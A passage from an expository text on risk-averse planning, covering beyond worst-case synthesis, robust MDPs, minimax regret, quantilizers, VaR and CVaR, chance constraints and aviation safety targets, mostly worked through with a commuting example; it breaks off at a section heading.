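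The loss from planning for the worst case can be larger. Randour describes a robot lawnmower that can cut the grass slowly on a sunny day, which takes 10 units of time and always works, or fast, which takes 2. Fast mowing is noisy and may wake a cat, which then attacks the mower, and repairs take 40 units. The controller in his example never mows fast, because an adversary could send the cat every time and the grass would never get cut. If the cat attacked only once in a thousand attempts, fast mowing would take about 2.04 units on average, ignoring fuel, compared with 10 for slow mowing.

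### Keeping the limit and a good average

The bicycle gets the employee to work 15 minutes before the limit, which is earlier than the meeting requires. Bruyère and colleagues therefore ask for less. The worst case only has to stay within the limit, and among the policies that achieve this, the employee takes the one with the lowest average time. They call this beyond worst-case synthesis. The algorithm that Randour and colleagues describe for it has four steps:

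1. Make the time used so far part of the state, as for any deadline, and treat everything beyond 60 minutes as a single state, "too late".
2. Mark "too late" as a state with no safe action.
3. Remove every action that might lead to a state with no safe action, however small the probability. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
4. Minimise the expected time using only the actions that remain.

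For the employee, step 3 removes the car, because the trip would take 71 minutes in heavy traffic. At the station, waiting 3 more minutes is safe only if the employee could still walk home and cycle afterwards. If t minutes have passed, this requires t + 3 + 2 + 45 ≤ 60, so t can be at most 10. The employee reaches the station after 2 minutes, so they can choose to wait at 2, 5 and 8 minutes, but not at 11.

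Step 4 then has little left to decide. The best policy is to try the train, wait up to three times if it is late, and then go home and cycle. Randour and colleagues describe this as giving up after three consecutive delays. The employee arrives after 37, 40, 43 or 46 minutes with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009, and after 58 minutes with probability 0.0001. The average is 37.33 minutes. (Randour and colleagues print 37.34, and Bruyère and colleagues 37.45.)

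The average travel time differs by only about a twentieth of a second per morning from that of always waiting for the train, so the firm limit of 58 minutes adds almost nothing to the employee's average. The car, however, is more than 4 minutes faster on average.

Repeating the calculation for other limits shows what each extra minute of tolerance buys:

| Limit in minutes | Best policy within the limit | Longest trip | Average |
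|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | None | | |
| 45 to 48 | Bicycle | 45 | 45 |
| 49 to 51 | Train, go home at the first delay | 49 | 38.2 |
| 52 to 54 | Train, wait once | 52 | 37.42 |
| 55 to 57 | Train, wait twice | 55 | 37.34 |
| 58 to 60 | Train, wait three times | 58 | 37.33 |
| 61 to 70 | Train, wait four times or more | 61 to 70 | 37.33 |
| 71 or more | Car | 71 | 33 |

Raising the limit from 45 to 49 minutes saves nearly 7 minutes on average, while raising it from 52 to 70 saves almost nothing. A designer who had chosen 45 because it sounded prudent would see from this table how much time a slightly higher limit saves.

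The combined problem is harder than either of its parts. The lowest worst case and the lowest average each take polynomial time to compute, and in both cases the employee can follow a policy that depends only on where they are. The combined policy requires memory, because the employee has to know how long they have already waited. The state space also grows with the limit. A limit of 60 minutes requires about 60 copies of each place, and the same limit measured in seconds requires about 3,600. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm avoids this kind of growth in every case.

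Ermon and colleagues combine a hard limit with any utility function by giving every outcome beyond the limit a utility of minus infinity. They acknowledge that this violates continuity, the assumption that also fails when a designer treats a death as infinitely bad. They tested the method on the road network of San Joaquin County in California, which has 18,263 junctions, using random travel times they invented. The limit improved the worst case between one pair of places without lengthening the average trip, but it lengthened the average trip between another pair. It is therefore worth computing the best average with and without the limit before deciding to impose it.

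They also point out a weakness in this method, which gives the same value, minus infinity, to every policy that might break the limit, although some break it by far more than others. It doesn't help an employee who has to be at work within 44 minutes, because every policy might take longer than that.

### Worst cases over probability models

In all these calculations, the adversary picks events. But a designer's probabilities are usually estimates, so the adversary can instead pick the probabilities, within limits. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) separates uncertainty, which is randomness with known probabilities, from ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. An ambiguity set contains every probability model the designer is not prepared to rule out. A Markov decision process (MDP) with such a set is called a robust MDP, and its solution is the policy with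 the best average result under the worst model in the set.

Take the choice between the car and always waiting for the train. Suppose that the employee knows the train's probabilities but not h, the probability of heavy traffic. On other days, the car takes 28.8 minutes on average (keeping light and medium traffic in their original proportions), so its overall average is

28.8 + 42.2 × h

This exceeds the train's 37.3 minutes if h is above about 0.203. An employee who has seen heavy traffic on a tenth of the mornings so far would estimate h at 0.1 and drive. But heavy traffic on ten mornings out of a hundred is much better evidence for that estimate than heavy traffic on two out of twenty.

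Iyengar uses the amount of data to set the size of the ambiguity set. It contains every distribution p that satisfies

Σ p × log(p / p̂) ≤ t

where p̂ is the observed frequency of each outcome and the sum on the left, the relative entropy, measures how far p is from the data. The designer picks a confidence level, and statistical theory gives the matching t. With two outcomes and 95% confidence, t is about 1.92 divided by the number of observations.

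| Mornings observed, a tenth of them with heavy traffic | Highest h in the set | Car's average under that h | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.253 | 39.5 | Train |
| 40 | 0.204 | 37.4 | Train, just |
| 100 | 0.164 | 35.7 | Car |
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 33.8 | Car |

The confidence level also matters. With 100 mornings and 99.9% confidence, h could be as high as 0.21 and the car's average as high as 37.7 minutes, so the employee would take the train. If the set contains only the estimated h, the employee maximises expected utility. If it contains every h from 0 to 1, the adversary picks heavy traffic every morning and the car counts as taking 71 minutes, as it does under Wald's rule. The designer can choose any degree of caution between these extremes, and more data automatically reduces that caution.

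For problems with many steps, Iyengar proves that a robust version of the usual recursion, the Bellman equation, gives the right answer:

V(s) = max over actions a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ]

V(s) is the best average reward that the agent can guarantee from state s onwards, P(s, a) is the set of possible models for action a in that state, and r is the reward for the move. The agent picks an action, the adversary picks the worst distribution from P(s, a), and the calculation moves back one step.

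Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) report in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that this kind of robustness requires practically no extra computation. In Iyengar's tests, robust value iteration took about as many rounds as ordinary value iteration, but each round took almost twice as long.

Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which the agent decides when to stop and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were right, but more than 2.5 times as much under the worst model in the set. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why the loss was small. He shows only three runs and calls the experiments preliminary, so these figures may not carry over to other problems.

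### Why the set usually splits state by state

The recursion works only if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in any other state. This property, which Iyengar calls rectangularity, lets the program find the worst distribution for each state and action separately.

Real ambiguity often does not split in this way. Suppose the employee does not know whether today is a school holiday. On school holidays the roads are clear but few trains run. A set that splits state by state lets the adversary combine term-time roads with holiday trains, so the resulting policy guards against a day that cannot occur.

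Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, has an example with two actions that shows another cost. It amounts to choosing between two doors again and again. One door leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent does not know which is which, but the doors never change. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before it, the policies compare as follows:

- An agent that must follow the same rule at every visit can do no better than toss a coin each time, which guarantees an average total of 2.37.
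- An agent that tosses a coin once, sees what is behind the door and remembers it gets 4.29.
- If the designer splits the ambiguity set by action, the adversary may put nothing behind either door, so the guaranteed total is 0.

Splitting the set has removed the one fact that made learning worthwhile, which is that one of the doors must be the good one.

Designers accept this because the alternative is hard to compute. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without rectangularity, even estimating the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard in general. They identify a class of linked sets that avoids this difficulty and give the first algorithms for evaluating policies on those sets. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies linked ambiguity in tasks that go on indefinitely, where the agent's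 goal is a high long-run average reward. A Bellman-type equation typically fails in that setting too.

Even among sets that do split, the shape affects how hard the problem is to compute. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, proves that policy iteration, a standard method, is fast if the set limits either the sum of all errors in the probabilities or the largest single error, and proves hardness results for other ways of measuring the errors. But fast computation is a poor reason to choose a set. Iyengar recommends against sets based on the largest single error because he sees no statistical basis for them, and so no good way to set their size.

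If the designer can list the possible worlds, a linked set may be manageable. Randour and colleagues consider a variant of the commute in which there may be a rail strike, a road accident, both or neither, and the employee doesn't know which in advance. The employee wants to arrive, with probability 0.95, within 40 minutes if there is no strike, within 50 if there is only a strike, and within 75 if there are both. One policy meets all three demands. The employee walks to the station and waits at most twice. If no train comes, they run home and take the car, and they leave the highway for a slower road if they twice fail to make progress. Like the agent with the two doors, the employee uses the first few minutes to find out which world they are in.

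Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, limit the adversary in another way. They regard a fully adversarial model as too pessimistic, since it can rule out efficient routes needlessly, and instead count how many disturbances it takes to make a policy fail. A drone that flies close to some trees may crash after one gust of wind, while a drone on a wider path can survive one. The same kind of count separates the commuter's car from the train, although Wald's rule rejects both. With a limit of 60 minutes, a single traffic jam makes the car late, but the train is late only after eight delays in a row. The count does not need exact probabilities, but it assumes that every disturbance is equally serious.

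### Regret

Leonard Savage proposed a different way of comparing policies in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). A policy's regret in a given situation is how much worse its result is than the best result any available policy would have achieved there. Under the minimax regret rule, an agent chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

After 20 mornings of data, the ambiguity set for heavy traffic runs from about 0.002 to 0.253. The averages at the two ends, in minutes, are:

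| | Heavy traffic rare | Heavy traffic common | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 28.9 | 39.5 | 2.1 |
| Train | 37.3 | 37.3 | 8.5 |

Maximin over the models selects the train, because 37.3 is lower than 39.5. Minimax regret selects the car, because the driver loses only 2.1 minutes compared with the train if heavy traffic is common, while a train passenger loses 8.5 minutes compared with the car if it is rare. Maximin doesn't count those 8.5 minutes because they are a missed gain in the favourable model. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013), in *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, apply regret to MDPs, where most earlier work on robust policies had used maximin.

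The rule has the well-known defect that adding an option can reverse the order of two others. Suppose a bus company adds an express service that runs more often if heavy traffic is common, so that it takes 30 minutes on average in that case and 45 otherwise. The bus has a maximum regret of 16.1 minutes, so the employee does not take it. But it improves the best achievable result when heavy traffic is common, which raises the car's maximum regret to 9.5 minutes, while the train's stays at 8.5. The employee therefore switches from the car to the train. Maximin does not have this defect.

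Minimax regret makes most sense when some losses are unavoidable. If a strike and an accident together would make every route slow, maximin may choose a route based entirely on that day, even though the choice would hardly matter then. Minimax regret gives that day little weight because no policy could do much better. It is less suitable where a disaster is possible, because the risk of missing a large gain is little excuse for breaking something valuable.

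### Protection against costs that nobody listed

A worst-case calculation protects only against costs that the designer has included. The paperclip agent that saves electricity by using a great deal of land has a cost missing from its utility function. Jessica Taylor proposed a hedge against such omissions in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer chooses a plan as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution over plans, for instance the plans that human operators tend to use.
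2. Rank the plans by the utility function that the designer has written down, which may be incomplete.
3. Keep the top 1%, measured by probability under the trusted distribution, and draw a plan at random from this part in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

Keeping only 1% of the distribution makes each remaining plan at most 1/0.01 = 100 times as likely as before. The expected harm from a plan drawn from that 1% is therefore at most 100 times the expected harm from one drawn from the full trusted distribution, provided harm is never negative. This bound holds even if the designer does not know what the harm consists of. Conditional value at risk, a measure of the tail described in the next section, is also a worst case over reweighted probabilities, with a similar cap on how much each probability can increase.

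Suppose one human plan in 100,000 does 1,000 points of hidden damage, so the expected damage from a randomly chosen human plan is 0.01 points. If all the damaging plans score well on the written utility function, a quantilizer picks one with probability 1 in 1,000, and the expected damage is 1 point. An agent that maximised the written utility could pick a damaging plan every time and do 1,000 points of damage. Taylor proves that no other way of choosing gets a higher expected utility with the same protection against every possible cost.

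An agent that stops at a 95% chance of success could still reach that figure by covering a continent with computers. A quantilizer also partly addresses this problem, because it almost never takes such an action if human operators almost never do.

This protection depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If human operators cause a catastrophe once in a thousand plans, an agent limited by the factor of 100 could cause one as often as once in ten. The factor also grows when the agent draws a new plan at each of several steps and the harm depends on the whole sequence. After three such steps, a harmful sequence can be 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The designer can avoid this by having the agent draw one plan for the whole task, but then has to know how likely people are to produce each complete plan. An agent that stays close to what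 people do will also rarely find solutions that people would never have tried, and finding them may be the reason for building it.

### When maximin is defensible

The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In his example, someone in New York can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but they would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. The worst case in New York is a dull job and the worst case in Chicago is death, so maximin requires them to stay, however safe flying is. Harsanyi finds it irrational to let a bad outcome decide the choice no matter how unlikely it is, and he points out that anyone who followed the rule consistently could not cross a street or drive over a bridge.

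If we also count the possibility of dying in New York, both choices have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either job.

Harsanyi's target was the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who did not know their own place in society would choose its principles by a maximin rule. Rawls did not recommend the rule for everyday decisions. He gave three features of a situation that make it reasonable:

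- The person choosing has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The choice between the jobs has only the last feature. Accident rates for flights are well known, and the gain from the better job is large. So Rawls could agree with Harsanyi about Chicago and still defend maximin for choosing a society's principles. Rawls later wrote that maximin was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi thought it strange that a basic moral principle should depend on the scale of the problem.

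This defence depends mostly on its conditions. If nothing above the guaranteed minimum is worth much and the alternatives are dreadful, an agent that maximises expected utility will usually make the cautious choice too, unless it considers the dreadful outcomes very unlikely. So the disagreement is about whether the agent has any probabilities worth using. Harsanyi holds that a rational person can always assign some, equal ones if necessary. Rawls replies that such numbers are too arbitrary to justify a gamble with one's whole life. For an engineer, the answer depends on the case, because there is plenty of data on lorry brakes but very little on how a new kind of machine will behave once it is in wide use.

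Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, comes to a similar view about regulation in *Maximin* (2020). He calls the rule a terrible idea in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In one, the worst case is bad and fairly likely. In another, it is so bad that it is worth avoiding even at a low probability. Comparing expected costs and benefits gives the same advice in both, so they do not show that maximin is needed. In the third, very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones, and in the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein warns, avoiding a danger may be very expensive or rule out a very large benefit. He adds that a technology may have a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit, which a rule based only on bad outcomes leaves out.

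The employee's meeting satisfies only some of Rawls's conditions. Arriving early gains little and missing the meeting is unacceptable, but the probabilities are known. That is a reason to use the plan with the train and the bicycle, which the employee finds by keeping only the policies that respect the limit and then using the probabilities to choose among them.

### Which cases count as possible

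The option maximin selects depends on which events the model includes. Suppose the designer adds punctures to the commuting model, so that on one bicycle trip in a thousand the employee has to push the bicycle and arrives after 80 minutes. The worst cases are now 80 minutes by bicycle, 71 by car, and 75 for trying the train, going home and driving, so maximin selects the car. The employee switches from the bicycle, which would make them late for the meeting one time in a thousand, to the car, which makes them late one time in ten.

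If the designer then remembers that cars can break down, and that a breakdown means arriving after 120 minutes, maximin selects the bicycle again. The ranking depends on which mishaps the designer lists, and the option with the least complete list looks safest. This favours new technology over old, because people have had less time to find out how it fails.

The 60-minute limit has the same problem. Once the model includes punctures, no policy can guarantee meeting the limit, so the beyond worst-case algorithm removes every action available at home and leaves the employee without a plan. Robust MDPs are less sensitive to adding a single event, because they weight a puncture by its probability under each model. But if nobody thought of punctures when recording the data, no model in the set includes them, and raising the confidence level does not help.

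A designer could exclude events that are too unlikely to matter. Ermon and colleagues mention a criterion that excludes outcomes with a probability below some α and takes the worst of the rest. With α = 0.005, it would exclude the punctures and, if they are equally rare, the breakdowns. But the designer would then have to estimate the probabilities of rare events, which Wald's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

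## Measuring and limiting the tail

Value at risk, a measure banks use, is roughly the worst outcome that remains after the rarest ones are left out. To use it, the designer again needs probabilities and has to decide how much of the distribution counts as its tail. Let Z be the loss under a policy, for example the minutes a journey takes, and let α be the fraction of cases in the tail, such as 0.1 for the worst tenth.

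### Two measures of the tail

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, write it as an average of VaRs:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_τ(Z) dτ, with τ running from 0 to α

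People in finance often state 1 − α instead, so a "95% CVaR" is the average over the worst 5%. For the commuter, with α = 0.1, the figures in minutes are:

| | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 31 | 71 |
| Train, always waiting | 37.3 | 37 | 40.3 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The car's VaR is only 31 minutes because the probability of a longer trip is exactly 0.1, but every trip in its worst tenth takes 71 minutes. The train's worst tenth is the mornings with at least one delay, when the trip takes 40⅓ minutes on average. An employee would therefore drive to minimise VaR but take the train to minimise CVaR.

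If the worst fraction α of outcomes ends partway through a group of equal outcomes, CVaR counts only enough of that group to fill the fraction. With α = 0.05, the train's tail contains the 1% of mornings that take more than 40 minutes, which average 43.3, and enough of the mornings that take exactly 40 to make up the other 4%. The CVaR is (0.01 × 43.3 + 0.04 × 40) / 0.05 = 40.7 minutes. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR in general as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it.

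With α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the commuter, the choice changes twice in between:

| Size of the tail, α | Lowest CVaR |
|---|---|
| Above 0.61 | Car |
| 0.0017 to 0.61 | Train |
| Below 0.0017 | Bicycle |

So the employee doesn't have to choose α precisely. Any tail between the worst 1 in 600 mornings and the worst 60% leads them to take the train.

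VaR has a serious weakness, which Majumdar and Pavone illustrate with two sets of costs:

| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of the first controller | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Costs of the second controller | 1 | 1.99 | 10,000,000,000 |

With α = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second and accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion to lower its VaR by 0.01. The CVaR is about 2.67 for the first controller and 6.7 billion for the second. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad event, has the same weakness as VaR, because P(Z > z) ≤ α holds exactly when VaR_α(Z) is at most z, and neither depends on how far the loss exceeds z. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events, such as hitting an obstacle, but not for losses of very different sizes.

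### Computing CVaR

CVaR seems to require finding VaR first and then averaging beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to get both from one minimisation:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over c of { c + (1/α) × E[max(Z − c, 0)] }

One can think of c as the time that the employee sets aside for the trip. Each minute beyond it costs 1/α minutes, which is 10 if α is 0.1. For the car, different values of c give:

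- c = 21: 21 + 10 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 50) = 141
- c = 31: 31 + 10 × (0.1 × 40) = 71
- c = 50: 50 + 10 × (0.1 × 21) = 71
- c = 80: 80 + 0 = 80

The minimum is 71, and every c from 31 to 71 attains it. The smallest of these, 31, is the VaR. The 1999 proof assumes that the loss varies continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers cases like the commuter's. These cases matter in practice because many models consist of a finite list of scenarios.

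The formula is useful because the designer can minimise over the decision and c at the same time. With q sampled scenarios and one extra unknown u for each, the problem becomes:

minimise c + (u₁ + … + u_q) / (α × q), subject to

- u_k ≥ 0
- u_k ≥ (loss in scenario k) − c

This is a linear program if the loss depends linearly on the decision, as it does when an investor divides money among funds. Minimising VaR over scenarios is harder because the search can get stuck in local minima.

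Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a portfolio of large-company shares, government bonds and small-company shares. They proved that if losses are normally distributed and the investor's minimum return is a binding constraint, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio. The choice of measure therefore matters most when tails differ in shape, as they do for the car and the train.

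### What a measure of risk should satisfy

One can choose between such measures by listing properties that any sensible measure should have. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone add two more and argue for all six in robotics. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot may do, and they define the robot's risk as the size of that deposit.

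- **Monotonicity:** If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- **Translation invariance:** A certain extra cost of 100 dollars raises the deposit by 100 dollars.
- **Positive homogeneity:** If all costs double, the deposit doubles.
- **Subadditivity:** The deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits.
- **Comonotone additivity:** If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum.
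- **Law invariance:** Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

The first four are the coherence axioms. The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six, while VaR fails subadditivity.

Suppose that each of two robots independently does 100 dollars of damage with probability 0.04. With α = 0.05, each has a VaR of zero, so the agency demands no deposit for either. But the chance that at least one does damage is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 0.078, so their joint VaR is 100 dollars. A company could avoid the deposit by registering its robots one at a time. With CVaR, each robot needs a deposit of 80 dollars, and the pair together needs about 103 dollars rather than 160, because the two are unlikely to do damage at once.

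Another popular measure in robotics is the mean plus a multiple of the variance, which fails even monotonicity. Suppose that in four equally likely situations, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher and is lower in one situation. But its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimising this measure would choose the second controller because its costs vary less.

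Some of the six axioms are less convincing than others. Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity by saying that doubling all costs only changes the units. But doubling the damage a robot does is different from expressing the same damage in another currency. If the owner can survive a loss of one million dollars but not two, the larger loss may be more than twice as bad. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity makes sense for a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, since it can't do one without the other.

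The axioms still leave a wide choice. Every measure that satisfies all six is an average of CVaRs with different values of α. For instance, the commuter could give weight w to the worst tenth and 1 − w to the overall mean:

- Car: 33 + 38 × w
- Train: 37.3 + 3 × w

The train is better than driving if w, the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes, is above about 0.12, so a weight of only an eighth is enough for the employee to switch.

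The theory has influenced regulation. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014. They suggest that regulators may one day require robots to use officially approved risk measures too.

### Limits on bad outcomes

A designer can limit a measure of the tail instead of minimising it, and let the agent minimise something else within that limit. In a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), the agent minimises one average cost while keeping others below stated limits. A chance constraint fits this form if one of the limited costs is 1 when the bad event happens and 0 otherwise.

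As with the threshold in the section on values, the best policy may be random. Suppose the employee wants the lowest average time but accepts at most a 5% chance of a trip over 40 minutes. The chance is 10% by car and 1% by train, so they can drive on a randomly chosen 44% of mornings, for an average of 35.4 minutes. If they instead limit the average time beyond 40 minutes to one minute per trip, they can drive on 32% of mornings, since the average excess is 3.1 minutes by car and 0.03 by train.

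If the car trip in heavy traffic took 171 minutes instead of 71, the chance constraint would still permit driving on 44% of mornings, because it does not depend on how long the delays are. The limit on average excess would permit driving on only 7%.

An acceptable average can still include a rare, very large loss. Krokhmal and colleagues instead limit CVaR, using several limits at once to shape the distribution. For example, an employee could require that the worst tenth of trips average at most 45 minutes and the worst hundredth average at most 60 minutes.

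Chance constraints are awkward for long plans because every step adds some risk. *Planning algorithms evaluate probability of success, suggest low-risk alternatives* (Hardesty, 2015) describes how Brian Williams's group at MIT deals with this. The designer sets the total risk allowed for the mission, and the program divides it among the parts. The total risk cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, even if delays in different parts have a common cause.

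How to divide the budget matters. Suppose a bus crosses some side streets and then a bridge, and the designer accepts a 10% chance that any part overruns its schedule. These invented figures show how many minutes the timetable has to allow for each part:

| Risk for side streets | Minutes | Risk for bridge | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10.5 | 1% | 30 | 40.5 |
| 5% | 11 | 5% | 20 | 31 |
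| 1% | 12 | 9% | 15 | 27 |

Most of the risk budget should go to the bridge, where accepting more risk saves the most time. The sum of the two risks is only an upper bound on the total risk. If both overruns happened only on the same rainy days, an even split would give a total risk of 5%, and the bus timetable would be slower than necessary.

If no plan satisfies the limits, the MIT program suggests which limits to relax. It might propose running buses every 12 minutes instead of every 10, or adding a bus. In Hardesty's example of a personal assistant, a driver from Boston has a 66% chance of meeting all their conditions for a trip, and moving lunch from 12:30 to 1:00 raises that chance to 99%. NASA and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution have planned missions with software built on the same framework.

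Masahiro Ono, Marco Pavone and two colleagues applied a similar bound to space exploration in *Chance-constrained dynamic programming with application to risk-aware robotic space exploration* (2015). Their algorithm limits the expected number of violations, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. It searches for the penalty on violations at which the policy just meets the limit. They tested it on simulated Mars landings with real terrain data and four million states per time step. The bound made the policies only slightly more cautious than necessary.

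This search also helps with the problem, raised in the section on values, that nobody knows in advance how large a penalty for failure should be. In the river example, a designer who accepts a 3% chance of failure can let the program find a penalty that makes the agent walk upstream and then swim.

### Targets that depend on severity

A single limit on failure treats a broken reading light and a crash alike. Aviation regulators set a different limit for each level of severity. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its guidance AMC 25.1309, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, use the same orders of magnitude for failures of systems on large aircraft:

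| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. If the designer set the limits so that every category contributed the same expected harm, a catastrophe would count as 10,000 times as bad as a major failure. The limits therefore imply roughly how bad each category is relative to the others, although nobody has to state what a death is worth.

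EASA explains how regulators arrived at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a target for all systems together of one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own admission, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allotted each a hundredth of the total.

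The number of types of catastrophic failure matters as much as the limit on each. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years fly 90 million hours. If one type of failure has a one in a billion chance of happening per hour, it would happen 0.09 times on average. A hundred types, each exactly at that limit, would cause nine catastrophes on average. If a design had a thousand types, engineers could meet every limit and still miss the overall target by a factor of ten.

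The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. An engineer who calculates that a bolt breaks only once in ten billion hours must still provide a backup, in case the calculation is wrong.

### When the plan changes halfway

Unlike a policy chosen for its average outcome, a policy with the best CVaR at the start can look wrong later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) note in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* that risk over several periods raises new questions of this kind because information arrives along the way.

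Suppose the commuter drives and, on the one morning in ten with heavy traffic, reaches a junction where they have two options:

- Staying on the highway makes the whole trip last 71 minutes.
- Taking a side road makes it last 50 minutes with probability 0.8 and 100 minutes with probability 0.2, or 60 minutes on average.

At home, the employee compares the worst tenth of all mornings, which are the mornings with heavy traffic. The CVaR is 60 minutes for the side road and 71 for the highway, so they plan to take the side road. At the junction, they apply the same criterion to the trips that are still possible. The worst tenth of these takes 100 minutes by the side road and 71 by the highway, so they stay on the highway.

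Majumdar and Pavone would object to the plan made at home because they hold that a decision should not depend on scenarios the robot knows can no longer occur. The side road was part of the best plan only because nine mornings in ten have no heavy traffic, which is no longer relevant at the junction.

They also describe a case in which a plan is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every state that may follow. These invented numbers work in the same way. A robot does one of two jobs with equal probability, and positive numbers are losses:

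| Job | Three equally likely results |
|---|---|
| First | 10, −10, −10 |
| Second | 20, −20, −20 |

The owner accepts a job if the average of the worst two thirds of its results is at most zero. Each job passes, with an average of exactly zero. Before the owner knows which job it will be, the worst four of the six results are 20, 10, −10 and −10, which average 2.5. So the owner turns down the work, although they would accept it once they knew which job it was.

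To avoid such contradictions, Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time. The agent finds the CVaR of the last step's cost, adds it to the cost of the step before, takes the CVaR of the result, and repeats this back to the start. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* adds this kind of consistency to the axioms for coherence. With this method, the agent counts the side road at the junction as 100 minutes and the highway as 71, whether it is still at home or already on the way.

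However, the resulting number is hard to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone admit, because it is no longer the average over the worst tenth of trips. With three steps, taking the worst tenth at each step can make the result depend on the worst thousandth of cases, so the agent becomes more cautious as its plans get longer, even though nobody decided that it should.

A designer who cares about the worst tenth of whole trips can keep the original criterion and make the agent follow the plan that criterion gives. Under Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the agent minimises the average number of minutes beyond a fixed allowance c, which is an ordinary MDP if the state includes the time used so far. Randour and colleagues enlarge the state in the same way for deadlines. The designer solves the problem for different values of c and keeps the plan that does best on the original criterion. With c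 = 31, both options at the junction are already over the allowance, so every further minute counts equally and the agent takes the side road, which is quicker on average.

The enlarged state space can be very big, so many programs track a risk level instead, as a shortcut. In the commuting example, the level is 0.1 at home and becomes 1 at the junction, because every outcome from there is in the worst tenth overall. In general, the program models an adversary who divides the tail among the possible next states, and it calculates the agent's best action for each state and level.

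Jia Lin Hau, Erick Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this popular shortcut can fail for CVaR, however finely the program divides the levels. An invented example shows why. A depot sends a robot to one of two warehouses with equal probability. At the first, the robot can do the job safely at a cost of 6, or gamble on equal chances of a cost of 10 or 0. At the second, the job costs 4. The average cost over the worst half of outcomes is 6 if the robot plays safe and 7 if it gambles.

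The shortcut gives 5.67, which no policy achieves, because it lets the robot change its action depending on how the adversary divides the tail. The robot gambles if the adversary counts every outcome in the first warehouse, since the gamble's average loss is only 5, and plays safe if the adversary counts fewer of them. The adversary's best compromise gives 5.67. But a real robot must settle on a policy first, and that policy determines which outcomes belong to the tail. The program therefore underestimates the risk and might even choose the gamble. Hau and colleagues found that a similar decomposition does work for VaR.

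### Learning from the worst episodes

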